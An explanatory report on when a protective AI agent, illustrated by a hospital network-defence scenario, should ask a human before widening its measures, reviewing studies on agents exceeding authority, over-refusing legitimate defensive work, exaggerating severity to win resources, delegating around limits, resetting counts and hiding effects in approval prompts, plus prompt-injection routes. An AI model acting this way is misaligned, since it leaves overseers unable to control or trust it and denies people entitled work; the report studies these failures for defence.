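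The remaining trigger is a situation that the mandate did not foresee. Ordinary software can handle an unforeseen action. In the approval gate that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes, the software first blocks whatever a "deny" rule covers, then approves whatever an "allow" rule covers, and sends everything else to a human. The designers sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. If the categories are too coarse, the gate blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, they take a lot of time to maintain.

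Unforeseen circumstances are harder to detect than unforeseen actions. The hospital's list includes isolating a workstation, but whoever wrote the mandate may not have imagined a surgeon using that workstation to view scans during an operation. One approach is to measure how far current data differ from the data used to build the system. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tried this in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, with a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be dangerously warm for salmon. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, the detector flagged every case as unfamiliar, so an expert had to review all of them. That was the best policy by the paper's cost measure at eight of the ten stations, but only if the expert never made a mistake and had unlimited time. Data from a hospital network also look unusual during an attack, so a similar detector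 might send every decision to the engineer in the very emergencies the hospital bought the agent to handle. It would also miss a change that leaves the data looking normal.

The table applies the six triggers, with invented settings, to the hospital at 02:10. It assumes the agent has already isolated five workstations and is 90% sure it should isolate the other 35 machines.

| Trigger | Setting | Result at 02:10 |
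|---|---|---|
| Scope boundary | Five workstations at once, no clinical servers | The agent must ask about a sixth workstation and about the pump controller |
| Irreversibility | Ask if staff cannot undo the action within ten minutes | No request for workstations; a request for the pump controller only if the setting takes patients into account |
| Systems affected | Ask above ten machines per step | A request if the agent proposes all 35 together, but not if it proposes them singly |
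| Budget | Five isolations per incident | The agent must ask, because it has none left |
| Low confidence | Ask below 80% | No request |
| Unforeseen situation | Ask if the mandate does not fit the case | Depends on whether the agent recognises that nobody planned for such a wide intrusion |

If the hospital had relied on low confidence alone, its agent would have isolated all 40 machines without asking anyone.

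### Setting levels by type of action

An agent can do much more damage by deleting files than by reading logs, so a single setting for the whole agent will be too strict for some of its actions or too loose for others. The Security Autonomy Matrix, which the security specialist Lenny Zeltser presents on the website of the training organisation SANS, sets a separate level for each type of action. It is a table with one row for each security workflow in which an agent's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. Zeltser sorts actions into five types (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each type one of five levels:

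- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- Supervised: the AI acts, but only after a person approves each action.
- Conditional: the AI acts within set limits and a person handles the exceptions.
- Independent: the AI acts alone and a person audits its actions afterwards.

An agent that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes on its own but need approval for each deletion. Zeltser's test is to weigh the "blast radius" of a mistake, meaning how much it affects, against how fast somebody can reverse it. The agent may act alone only if somebody can reverse the mistake before the damage spreads. A team can sometimes meet this test by changing the action. If the agent quarantines suspicious emails instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore any legitimate ones, so the agent no longer needs approval for routine removals.

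Isolating a machine counts as a write, and the hospital's agent has Conditional autonomy over it. The agent asks at 02:10 because that level has a limit of five workstations. The type of action alone would not trigger the request, since isolating a sixth workstation is the same type as isolating the fifth. A hospital that used the matrix without writing down such limits would know which of its agent's actions were dangerous, but not how many it had authorised.

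The matrix also has triggers for reconsidering an agent's autonomy. Every grant of autonomy expires on a set date. A team might also withdraw the phishing agent's autonomy if it removed two legitimate messages in a quarter, or review it after a significant change to the underlying model, since the agent's record comes from the old one. These triggers catch slow deterioration that checks on single actions would miss, but only after some mistakes have happened.

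AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* instead sorts whole systems into four categories according to their agency and human oversight. That helps a company choose security controls for a new system. It's less useful for deciding when an agent should ask, because the hospital's agent would be in the same category whether it was reading logs or isolating machines.

### Triggers inside and outside the agent

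An agent can check for itself whether a trigger applies, or separate software can check each command before it takes effect. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) favour the first approach. Their agent consults a layered set of written rules before every consequential action, then proceeds, corrects itself or escalates. They argue that this produces more consistent compliance than outside enforcement, by analogy with employees who have absorbed their company's rules. But they concede that a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and that text planted by an attacker can change how it reads the rules. An intruder who can write to a log that the hospital's agent reads could plant such text there.

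Outside software is more dependable when it checks a fact than when it makes a judgment. Wang and colleagues compare two ways to control which files an agent reads. A rule that permits only files in one project folder gives the same result every time. A model deciding whether a system file is "relevant" to fixing a web application must make assumptions about the user's computer, intentions and tolerance for risk, and an attacker can influence each of those assumptions.

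At the hospital, a program can enforce the limit of five and the ban on clinical servers no matter how convincing a fake intrusion is, but it can't look up whether isolating a machine would do more good than harm. Engineers can also test such limits before anything goes wrong, and checking them takes almost no time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports that the core of such a policy engine makes decisions within a few microseconds, but the paper doesn't test a full system with a live agent.

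A check outside the agent can still depend on judgement rather than fact. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate model reviews each action before it runs. According to documentation quoted in Willison's (2026) *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this model blocks actions that exceed the task's scope or target systems it doesn't recognise as trusted. A model therefore decides where these boundaries lie. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode blocked 89% of a set of clearly dangerous commands. This is far better than the human testers managed, but Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, points out that it leaves 11%. He also doubts that any version could stop an attack hidden in an ordinary-looking instruction to install a software package, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could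 do harm.

Models also overestimate risk. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave 30 model configurations 106 workplace scenarios, each with a proposed action and the evidence for and against it. The models had to proceed or hold, and asking a human counted as holding. They wrongly held 28.1% of the authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones. In one scenario, an agent was about to send a single debt notice after signed checks had confirmed the legal basis, the debtor's eligibility and due process. Of the 30 configurations, 24 held the notice, presumably because it resembled an Australian scandal over unlawful debt notices. A hospital agent that made the same mistake would ask for permission to isolate workstations it was already authorised to isolate. Judging a proposed action with all the evidence laid out is also easier than noticing in the middle of a task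 that it is time to ask. The next section covers how often agents cross boundaries when nobody prompts them to stop.

Boundaries need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability. The hospital would have to list every new clinical device before connecting it. Models cannot yet be relied on to write the rules instead. In one system that Wang and colleagues cite, automatically generated rules covered only about 71% of the necessary constraints. Even so, a missing entry in a list is easier to find and correct than a model's tendency to misjudge certain situations.

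### When is asking worth the cost?

Designers can also decide when an agent should ask by weighing the harm a review could prevent against the burden and delay of asking. Let *q* be the chance that a proposed expansion is right, *H* the harm if it is wrong, and *d* the chance that the reviewer stops a wrong one. Let *c* be the burden on the reviewer's attention and *D* the expected harm from delay.

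If the agent acts without asking, the expected harm is (1 − *q*)·*H*. If it asks, a wrong expansion does harm only when the reviewer fails to stop it, so the expected harm falls to (1 − *q*)·*H*·(1 − *d*), but the hospital also bears *c* + *D*. Asking is therefore better when

(1 − *q*)·*H*·*d* > *c* + *D*

Suppose the agent is 90% likely to be right, and a wrong expansion would do 500 units of harm. Asking does 12 units of harm, 2 from taking up the reviewer's attention and 10 from the delay. If the reviewer stops 80% of wrong expansions, asking prevents 0.1 × 500 × 0.8 = 40 units of expected harm. That is more than the 12 it causes, so the agent should ask.

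Real reviewers may do much worse. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 testers stopped it. That makes *d* 0.136, as for the reviewer in the previous section who approves 86.4% of bad expansions. A hospital engineer's figure could be quite different, because the testers were handling a coding agent's prompts and Anthropic was promoting a feature that replaces those prompts.

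| Reviewer | *d* | Harm prevented by asking | Cost of asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer (assumed) | 0.8 | 40 | 12 | Ask |
| Testers early in a session | about 0.17 | 8.5 | 12 | Act without asking |
| All testers | 0.136 | 6.8 | 12 | Act without asking |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 0.05 | 2.5 | 12 | Act without asking |

With these numbers, the agent asks only if the reviewer stops more than 24% of wrong expansions.

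The rule leaves out several things that can change the answer. One is that reviewers sometimes refuse expansions that would have helped. If the reviewer refuses a fraction *r* of right expansions, each worth *B*, the expected loss from asking rises by *q*·*r*·*B*. When *r* is 0.1 and *B* is 400, this adds 36 and brings the total to 48. The agent would then act without asking, even if the reviewer catches 80% of wrong expansions.

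The rule also compares asking only with acting, and leaves out the option of keeping the measures as they are. In the example, acting without asking does an expected 50 units of harm, so the agent would do better to change nothing if a correct expansion brings less than about 56 units of benefit. The rule also treats each request separately, although each request the engineer answers may make the next answer worse.

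Yu and colleagues use a more complete version for their river model. Their rule sends a case to the expert when the expected harm from the model's error exceeds the burden of review plus the expected harm from the expert's own misses and false alarms. They assume that missing a dangerously warm day is as bad as 100 reviews and that a false alarm is as bad as three. With a perfect expert, the rule requires review when a prediction of safe water has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, or a prediction of warm water more than a 33% chance. A protective agent faces the same asymmetry, since failing to isolate an infected machine and isolating a healthy one rarely do equal harm.

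The results also suggest caution about sophisticated risk estimates. A model that combined six kinds of warning signal was slightly better at identifying likely errors than a plain confidence score. Yet the policy built on it had a higher daily loss, 0.567 review-equivalents against 0.416, and sent 44% of days to the expert instead of 31%. The river setting is very different from network defence, but there is no reason to expect risk to be easier to estimate precisely when an attacker supplies some of the evidence.

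How often an agent should ask a human can depend almost entirely on how harmful each kind of mistake is assumed to be. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) scored 125 deliberately difficult coding-agent actions and assumed that letting the worst ones through was 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. Under that assumption, sending almost everything to a human led to the least total harm. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change this result. Even the simulated reviewers disagreed about which actions were risky.

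A more serious problem is that *d* appears on the side of the rule that favours asking, so as reviewers get worse, the agent has less reason to ask them and acts alone more often. By the end of a long night, it would be making nearly all decisions alone because the engineer was too tired to check them. An attacker could cause this by sending the engineer many harmless requests. An attacker could also stop the agent from asking by planting evidence. If the evidence raised the agent's estimate of *q* from 0.9 to 0.98, asking the careful reviewer would prevent only 8 units of harm, and the agent would stop asking.

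This is a strong reason to make scope boundaries unconditional. The agent should ask before extending its measures to a sixth workstation, whatever the result of the cost rule. If the reviewer is weak, the remedy is still to improve the reviewing.

The rule is still useful to the people who set the boundaries, because they can estimate harms calmly and in advance with the relevant clinicians. Suppose wrongly isolating one ordinary workstation does 20 units of harm, and the other numbers stay the same. Even with the careful reviewer, asking would prevent only 1.6 units of harm and cause 12, so the hospital should probably let the agent isolate more workstations alone. If wrongly isolating the pump controller does 5,000 units of harm, asking prevents 68 units even with the reviewer who stops 13.6% of wrong expansions, so the controller belongs outside the boundary.

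### Hard cases

Suppose the hospital's agent isolates five workstations, reconnects them after ten minutes and isolates the next five. Each step complies with the mandate, but by 03:30 the agent will have interrupted work on all 39 workstations in the segment without ever having more than five isolated at once. Tallam points out that existing policy engines generally evaluate each request on its own, so they cannot detect a harmful sequence of permitted actions. The hospital needs a program outside the agent that keeps a count of the different machines isolated during an incident. The agent would then have to ask before isolating a sixth machine, even if it had already reconnected the first five. A person should decide when an incident ends, because an agent that can close an incident can reset the count.

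Time limits raise a similar problem. If an isolation lapses after an hour but the agent renews it every hour for a week, the machine has been offline for a week under a measure the hospital considered temporary. The software should therefore track the total duration, and the mandate should state how long the agent can keep a machine isolated before it has to ask. The agent needs to send its request well before the limit, because the machine may still be infected and the engineer needs time to answer. Although the agent can renew an isolation within that limit, it should never be able to renew its own authority. Wang and colleagues found that the permissions of coding agents mostly only grow during a session, as users click "always allow" and rarely go back to remove anything.

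Extra monitoring is easy to overlook because it blocks nothing, and a trigger that counts disconnected machines won't detect it. But if the agent starts recording the contents of network traffic to find the intruder, it may collect patient records that its mandate doesn't cover, and nobody can undo a disclosure. The useful test is whether the agent will see new data. Checking the same logs every minute instead of every hour is within its scope, but opening patient records expands that scope and needs a request. The danger is greater if the agent can also send data elsewhere. Tallam's design can forbid an agent that has read confidential material from sending anything outside for the rest of the session, even though each action would be acceptable separately.

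An agent can also widen its measures by passing the task to another agent. Suppose the hospital has a network management agent with authority to rewrite firewall rules. The defence agent is not allowed to rewrite them, but it could ask the management agent to block all traffic from the segment. The management agent would be acting within its own permissions, so a check on that agent alone would find nothing wrong. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with more authority misuses it on behalf of one with less.

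Tallam proposes limiting a delegated task to the permissions that every agent in the chain holds, so authority can only shrink as the task is passed on. The defence agent can isolate workstations but can't change firewall rules, so the management agent can't change them on its behalf. The request to block the segment would go to a human, as it would if the defence agent had tried to block it directly. This works only if each command carries a reliable record of who started it. If agents log in under a shared human identity, the record shows only that person's name and not which agent started the command.

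The agent could also keep the same actions but change the threshold at which it raises an alert. If it lowers the threshold, more workstations will show the "listed signs of an intrusion", and it may isolate machines that it would have left connected the day before. If it raises the threshold to reduce noise, it may miss intrusions, and the engineer will just see fewer alerts. Either change alters what the mandate permits in practice, even though it doesn't touch any machine. The hospital should treat any change to the threshold as an expansion and store the setting where the agent can't edit it. It should do the same for the confidence level below which the agent has to ask.

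A locked setting can't stop a language model from gradually interpreting the same signs more loosely, or differently after a vendor update. The hospital could test for this by giving the agent the same old alerts every month and checking whether its verdicts change. If they do, a person should decide whether the new interpretation is acceptable before the agent isolates anything else based on it.

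## Whether agents ask before exceeding their authority

Unless outside software enforces a limit, the hospital depends on its agent to notice the limit and stop. Researchers have measured how often agents do so, mostly when the agents are doing office work, coding or handling personal data. Nobody seems to have measured it for an agent with a protective mandate, so the hospital can't use the rates below as forecasts.

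### One run in five

In AuthorizationBench, Zhang and colleagues left forbidden actions technically possible. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its principal had asked, and turned each into a task with an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that would exceed the instruction. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of temptation to produce 286 tasks, all of which an agent can finish without taking a forbidden action.

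Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted each task at low and high reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. An agent framework is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's framework. Agents overstepped about as often in the runs where they completed the task (19.1%). When Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times with every agent, 24.3% of the agent-task pairs produced at least one overstep.

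More reasoning hardly changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but the effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%. A hospital that raises its agent's reasoning effort would have to test whether that helps or hurts.

The source of the temptation mattered more. In 87 pairs of otherwise similar tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when somebody had planted malicious text. The ordinary pressures include an old permission that no longer applies, an urgent item next to the assigned one, and a permitted route that takes longer than a forbidden shortcut. The hospital's agent could face all three at 02:10. It may remember that an engineer let it isolate ten machines last month, it can see infected machines next to the five it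 has isolated, and using its console is faster than asking the engineer.

Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where an overstep would do direct harm and 20.8% of runs where it wouldn't. The difference could be due to chance, so agents weren't clearly more careful when an overstep would do direct harm. The healthcare tasks are limited to office work with appointments and records. Each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so the benchmark doesn't show how agents behave over a long night.

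### Why the benefit of asking is uncertain

Agents in AuthorizationBench could contact a simulated user at any time, and they asked a question before finishing the task in 31.8% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked least often (8.3%) and Claude Sonnet 5 most often (45.6%). Agents overstepped their authority in 14.0% of these runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. After adjusting for model, framework, effort and field of work, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of an overstep were about 40% lower when the agent had asked (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.75).

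These results don't establish that asking prevents overreach, because agents weren't randomly assigned to ask. Some tasks may have boundaries that are easy to see, and an agent that sees a boundary is more likely both to ask about it and to respect it. The adjustment accounts for the field of work but not for differences between individual tasks. The count also includes every question asked before completion, even those unrelated to the forbidden action. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was too small to rule out chance at either effort level.

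The simulated user is also an unusually good reviewer. It always answers, refuses every forbidden action the agent proposes, and never widens the agent's authority. By comparison, most of the testers in Anthropic's study let a clearly dangerous command through. Zhang and colleagues say that researchers need to study real principals before concluding from the association that asking causes the benefit.

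The timing of an agent's questions is a better sign of whether it followed the rule than the number of questions. Of the 313 runs in which the agent both asked something and overstepped, it asked only after its first overstep in 214 (68.4%). An agent that isolates a sixth workstation and then asks whether that was all right has not followed the rule, though a count would still record a consultation.

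A recalculation from the paper's counts shows that agents that asked before any overstep later overstepped in 99 of 2,034 runs, or about 5%, compared with about 25% of all other runs. This comparison is biased in favour of asking, because an agent that oversteps in its first minute has no chance to ask first. A fair test would run the same tasks with and without a working channel to the user and compare all runs in each group.

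### When a shortcut is always on offer

Overreach is much more common in a test designed to provoke it. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks that can each be completed by a permitted route that takes effort, but that also offer an attractive forbidden route. In their example, an agent assigned to draft a follow-up email from a contact record also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox, without being told to, because the extra material would improve the draft.

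Of the 13 models, six completed at least 90% of the tasks, and those six overstepped in 43% to 61% of their runs. They were capable only in the sense of being good at these tasks. One of them, Qwen3.5-4B, is a very small model, and it overstepped in 45% of runs. Models with low overstepping rates often completed few tasks. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, overstepped in 2.9% of runs but completed only 27% of its tasks.

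Cao and colleagues note that these figures don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They kept a task only if an agent overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. One of the two models used in those runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate of overstepping, which the selection may partly explain. Many of the boundaries were also much less clear than the hospital's limit of five workstations, because they were unwritten and depended on what a reasonable professional would check first.

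Most of the oversteps were avoidable, since at least one model completed the task without overstepping in 86% of the analysed tasks. But a person who checked 20 tasks found the permitted route feasible in only 70%, so a few agents may have had no permitted way to succeed.

Security tasks had the second-highest overstep rate of the seven fields, at 41% across all models. Across all fields, the most common overstep was collecting too much data, usually early in the run. Agents tended to widen the task itself later. If a defence agent behaves similarly, it will open patient records before it isolates a sixth machine.

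Models tended to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. For the three models that overstepped most often, a task that produced at least one overstep did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. A few trial runs would therefore show a buyer many of an agent's weak spots.

Cao and colleagues also tried a framework that separates planning from carrying out the plan. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it reduced the overstep rate from 61% to 8%, but the success rate among runs that stayed within bounds fell from 94% to 23%. A hospital that measured only oversteps would see a large improvement and miss that the agent was failing at most of its tasks.

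### Telling an agent to ask

The hospital could instruct its agent to ask, or to stay within its scope. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on seven models with 720 requests involving personal data, such as "check my balance". It compared each agent's calls to data tools against the smallest set that the user's literal words required. Without a special instruction, agents averaged 1.72 times as many calls as necessary.

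| Instruction to the agent | Calls made, relative to the minimum | Share of necessary calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the tools on an exact list | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Ask one question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| Access only the minimum data | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| Do only what the user explicitly requested | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| State what the user wants before acting | 1.74 | 0.96 |

The instruction to ask almost eliminated the excess, but both its benefit and its drawback look larger in the test than they are. The simulated conversation ended when the agent asked something, so the agent made no calls in those cases. If agents asked in a fifth of the cases, they must have averaged about 1.36 in the rest to produce the overall figure of 1.09. The share of necessary calls was also low partly because some agents were waiting for an answer. The result shows that an instruction can make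 agents ask more often, but not whether they respect the answer. The instruction also concerned unclear requests, not missing authority.

The exact list worked best, but whoever writes it has to know in advance which tools the agent will need. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues added unnecessary tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to the number added. So if the hospital permits ten isolations because that feels safer than five, it should expect the agent to use the extra ones.

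Precise wording also reduced unnecessary calls. Agents made almost none when a request was precise, but made 2.7 times the minimum number of calls when it was vague. "Isolate up to five workstations that show these signs" should therefore produce less overreach than "keep the network safe", although nobody has tested these two instructions.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of costs. Let θ be the agent's estimate of the chance that a call is necessary, *c*⁻ the cost of leaving out a necessary call and *c*⁺ the cost of making an unnecessary one. Making the call is better when θ*c*⁻ > (1 − θ)*c*⁺, or

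θ > *c*⁺ / (*c*⁻ + *c*⁺)

If an agent judges leaving out a necessary call to be nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, it will make any call with more than a 10% chance of being necessary. The researchers offer this as a way to organise their results, not as a finding about what happens inside a model. If this is roughly right, protective agents will probably make more unnecessary calls than assistants that look up bank balances, because missing one machine can let an intruder back in, which the agent will judge to be very harmful.

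On the less precise requests, agents that had to give a reason for each call made more calls than agents that didn't, 2.42 times the minimum number compared with 2.28. Agents that had to remove unjustified calls made 1.74 times the minimum. Zhang, Wan and colleagues suggest that the models treated a stated reason as permission to make the call. A hospital that asks its agent to log why it needs a sixth workstation, without also making it wait for approval, could see a similar increase in unnecessary actions.

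The test's standard is strict enough to count some welcome calls as unnecessary. People who rated a sample of 340 unnecessary calls considered 71% unwanted and 12% wanted. The tools only retrieved data, so the test provides little evidence about actions that change a system.

### Agents that share a system

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) studies actions that change a system, and one of its two simulated settings is a queue of security incidents. Two agents work side by side, each with a written assignment, but both have permission to act on everything. An agent "crosses" when it changes something that belongs to the other. In the incident queue, each agent must resolve its own incident before a deadline, and both need the same escalation slot.

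The main experiment used the other setting, in which two agents prepare software releases on shared machines. Kanchi varied whether the agents competed, whether a list of possible actions included actions on the other agent's work, and whether the list included what those actions would achieve. The agents had the tools to cross in every condition. The table gives the number of episodes, out of 52, in which an agent crossed.

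| Reward | Action on the other's work | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent or competitive | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent crossed unless the action was on the list. A smaller trial in the incident queue showed the same pattern, and 43 of the 44 crossings there came from an agent that was waiting for the slot at the time. This suggests a simple precaution for the hospital. The console could list only the workstations the agent may isolate, instead of showing "isolate all 40" next to an estimate of how much that would reduce the risk. This might help less with an agent that works out its own options. The hospital's agent also has no rival to beat, but an agent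 that is losing to an intruder while it waits for an engineer is under similar pressure.

Newer models did much better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never exceeded their authority in 100 episodes, although doing so would have been to their advantage. The samples are small, so even with no violations in ten episodes of one condition, the true rate could be as high as 26%. Opus 5.5 may also have recognised that it was being tested. GPT-6 Astra didn't exceed its authority either, but it returned no text on most calls, so Kanchi doesn't count that as restraint.

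The reasons the newer Claude models gave for refusing are less reassuring for protective work. About 88% of their refusals mentioned harm or fairness to the other agent, and only about 28% mentioned whose job it was. At 02:10, leaving 35 machines connected seems to be the harmful choice. An agent that stays within its assignment only to avoid hurting somebody has little reason to stop when it believes that exceeding its authority would help.

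Kanchi also found that an agent could overreach without a crossing, by exaggerating the severity of its own incident and so pushing the other agent out of the slot. A few agents did this even when software blocked every crossing, and in one episode the other agent missed its deadline as a result. The hospital's agent could likewise overstate an intrusion to get its request approved.

### Tests closer to protection

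The best-known example of an AI model taking protective action on its own comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's capabilities and risks published in May 2025. Testers put the model in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line and included an instruction such as "take initiative". According to the passage Willison quotes, the model frequently took "very bold action", including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to the media and the police.

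A defence agent also locks somebody out when it disables an account. In these tests, nobody had given the model authority to do that, and it acted on its own reading of the evidence. Anthropic said that the behaviour had appeared only in test environments with very broad access to tools and unusual instructions that stressed initiative. A security agent may well have both. Anthropic advised users to be careful with instructions of this kind, and the same advice applies to telling a defence agent to "act decisively". The example shows that such instructions can lead to this behaviour, but because the model is now old, it doesn't show how often they do so today.

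*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, comes closer to testing the rule. In one family of its scenarios, some set in incident response, the agent reaches a serious decision that needs a person's approval. The agent fails if it goes ahead while the request is pending, takes an ambiguous reply or no reply as consent, or invents the authority to decide. A hospital agent that sends a proper request at 02:10 and then isolates the machines without approval at 02:12 would fail.

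None of these studies reports how an agent behaves when it has a protective mandate with a written limit, a danger that seems to require more than the limit allows, and a human it can ask. Research on network operations has a related gap. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud systems, audited 28 records of work with language models. Only 13 describe operational systems, and none demonstrates broad control without a person in the loop. The survey found much less evidence about agents that can change a system than about agents that read data and diagnose faults.

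A hospital could fill part of the gap itself by running the agent on a simulated copy of its network, letting an intrusion spread to a sixth workstation, and recording whether the agent asks first, isolates the machine and then asks, isolates it without asking, or does nothing. Half of the intrusions should be fake, and in some runs the engineer should refuse permission. The hospital would learn more about its own agent from a few dozen runs than from AuthorizationBench's 19.2% figure.

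### When the agent stops and tells nobody

An agent that does nothing can also leave the hospital exposed. Language models have learned to refuse requests that look like help with hacking, and defending a network involves many of the same words and techniques. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending live systems against professional attackers in a US competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals.

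| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's defences | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

An agent with this pattern would read the logs, recognise the intrusion and then balk at the work of stopping it.

The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. They refused half of the prompts that mentioned authorisation and also contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". People may mention authorisation mainly when a request is sensitive, which would explain part of the difference. But when Campbell and colleagues reworded prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suspect that the models have learned to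 associate such claims with attackers who pretend to have permission. This is a problem for a protective agent, because its instructions will almost certainly say that it has authority to defend the network.

The models date from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3), and each answered a single prompt in a chat, so current agents may refuse far less. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals are more dangerous in agents, because a person can reword a question while an agent may fail silently and even report that it has finished. They didn't test this, and designers can guard against silent failure by having an agent retry or report the refusal.

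Some newer evidence shows agents stopping short for other reasons. In AuthorizationBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort reached the 35-step limit in 22% of its runs, usually without completing the task. In one run, it was supposed to find a quarterly target in its workspace. It searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file until it ran out of steps, so it exceeded its authority and still failed to complete the task.

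A duty to ask before expanding its measures doesn't cover an agent that refuses to analyse a malicious file or runs out of steps, because that agent isn't trying to expand anything. Suppose the hospital's agent isolates two workstations, declines to examine the third and stops. It has stayed within its mandate, so it sends no request that would wake the engineer. The hospital should therefore require the agent to report any protective step that it can't or won't take, and have a separate program page the engineer if the agent becomes inactive while an incident is still open.

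## What a request must say and what an approval grants

Suppose the hospital's agent does ask at 02:10. The engineer wakes up, sees a message on a phone and can approve it with one tap. Refusing should be as easy as approving, so the request has to include the reasons for saying no. A poor request might read:

> Critical: active intrusion in the network segment that serves the infusion pumps. Approve containment of the segment to protect patients?

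If the intrusion is real, nothing in this message is false. But "containment of the segment" means disconnecting the 35 remaining machines, including the pump controller, so a step meant to protect patients could interrupt their drugs. The message also gives the engineer nothing to check and no option between everything and nothing. A better request asks for less and explains more:

| What the engineer needs | Entry in the request |
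|---|---|
| Exact action | Isolate the 12 workstations listed here for one hour |
| Systems affected | Nobody is using nine of them. Three are on ward 6, where staff would lose access to patient records. The pump controller stays connected. |
| Evidence | All 12 accepted log-ins from the account that the intruder used on the first five (log entries attached) |
| Weak points | A contractor doing maintenance could produce the same log-ins. The agent cannot see the maintenance calendar and has found no malicious file on any of the 12. |
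| Narrower alternatives | Isolate only the nine unused workstations, or have a person disable the account, which the agent may not do |
| Likely result of doing nothing | The first five stay isolated. At the rate since 01:40, the account would reach about six more machines by 02:40, possibly including the pump controller. |
| How to undo it | Staff can reconnect each workstation from the console in about two minutes |
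| Decision needed by | 02:25, because the list of 12 will probably be out of date after that |

The list of weak points may be the most useful entry, because the engineer can settle the main one by phoning the contractor. It is also the easiest for an agent to leave out. The hospital's software can reject a request with an empty field, but it can't stop the agent from filling the field with something useless. The deadline needs a reason, since an unexplained one only adds pressure to approve. Putting all 12 workstations in one request lets the engineer judge the whole plan, and reviewers refuse plans more often than single commands (see the next section).

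Professionals seem to look for much of this information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners considered an action's scope and risk, the task, and the environment when deciding on permissions. They also cared whether they could undo the action and work out afterwards what had happened.

### Commands that hide their effects

Coding agents often show the reviewer a command without explaining its effects, so the reviewer has to guess them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of several causes of the problems described in 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness that had not yet caused harm. Damage was not fully repairable in 40% of the harm and attack cases with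 a known outcome.

The user's review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects. One agent asked permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Another agent needed to replace one word in a file, but its prompt showed a chain of shell commands with error handling and a search at the end. That prompt also included an option to turn off approval for the editing command, which would have let the agent edit any file the same way without asking.

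People are more likely to report a disaster than an uneventful approval, so these counts don't show how often uninformative prompts cause harm. But the same problem can also occur with commands that don't involve files. An engineer could carefully read the short, clear command "Isolate segment 4" without learning that the segment contains a pump controller.

### Misleading without lying

Even a complete description of the next step can mislead, because earlier steps may be what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the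 request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

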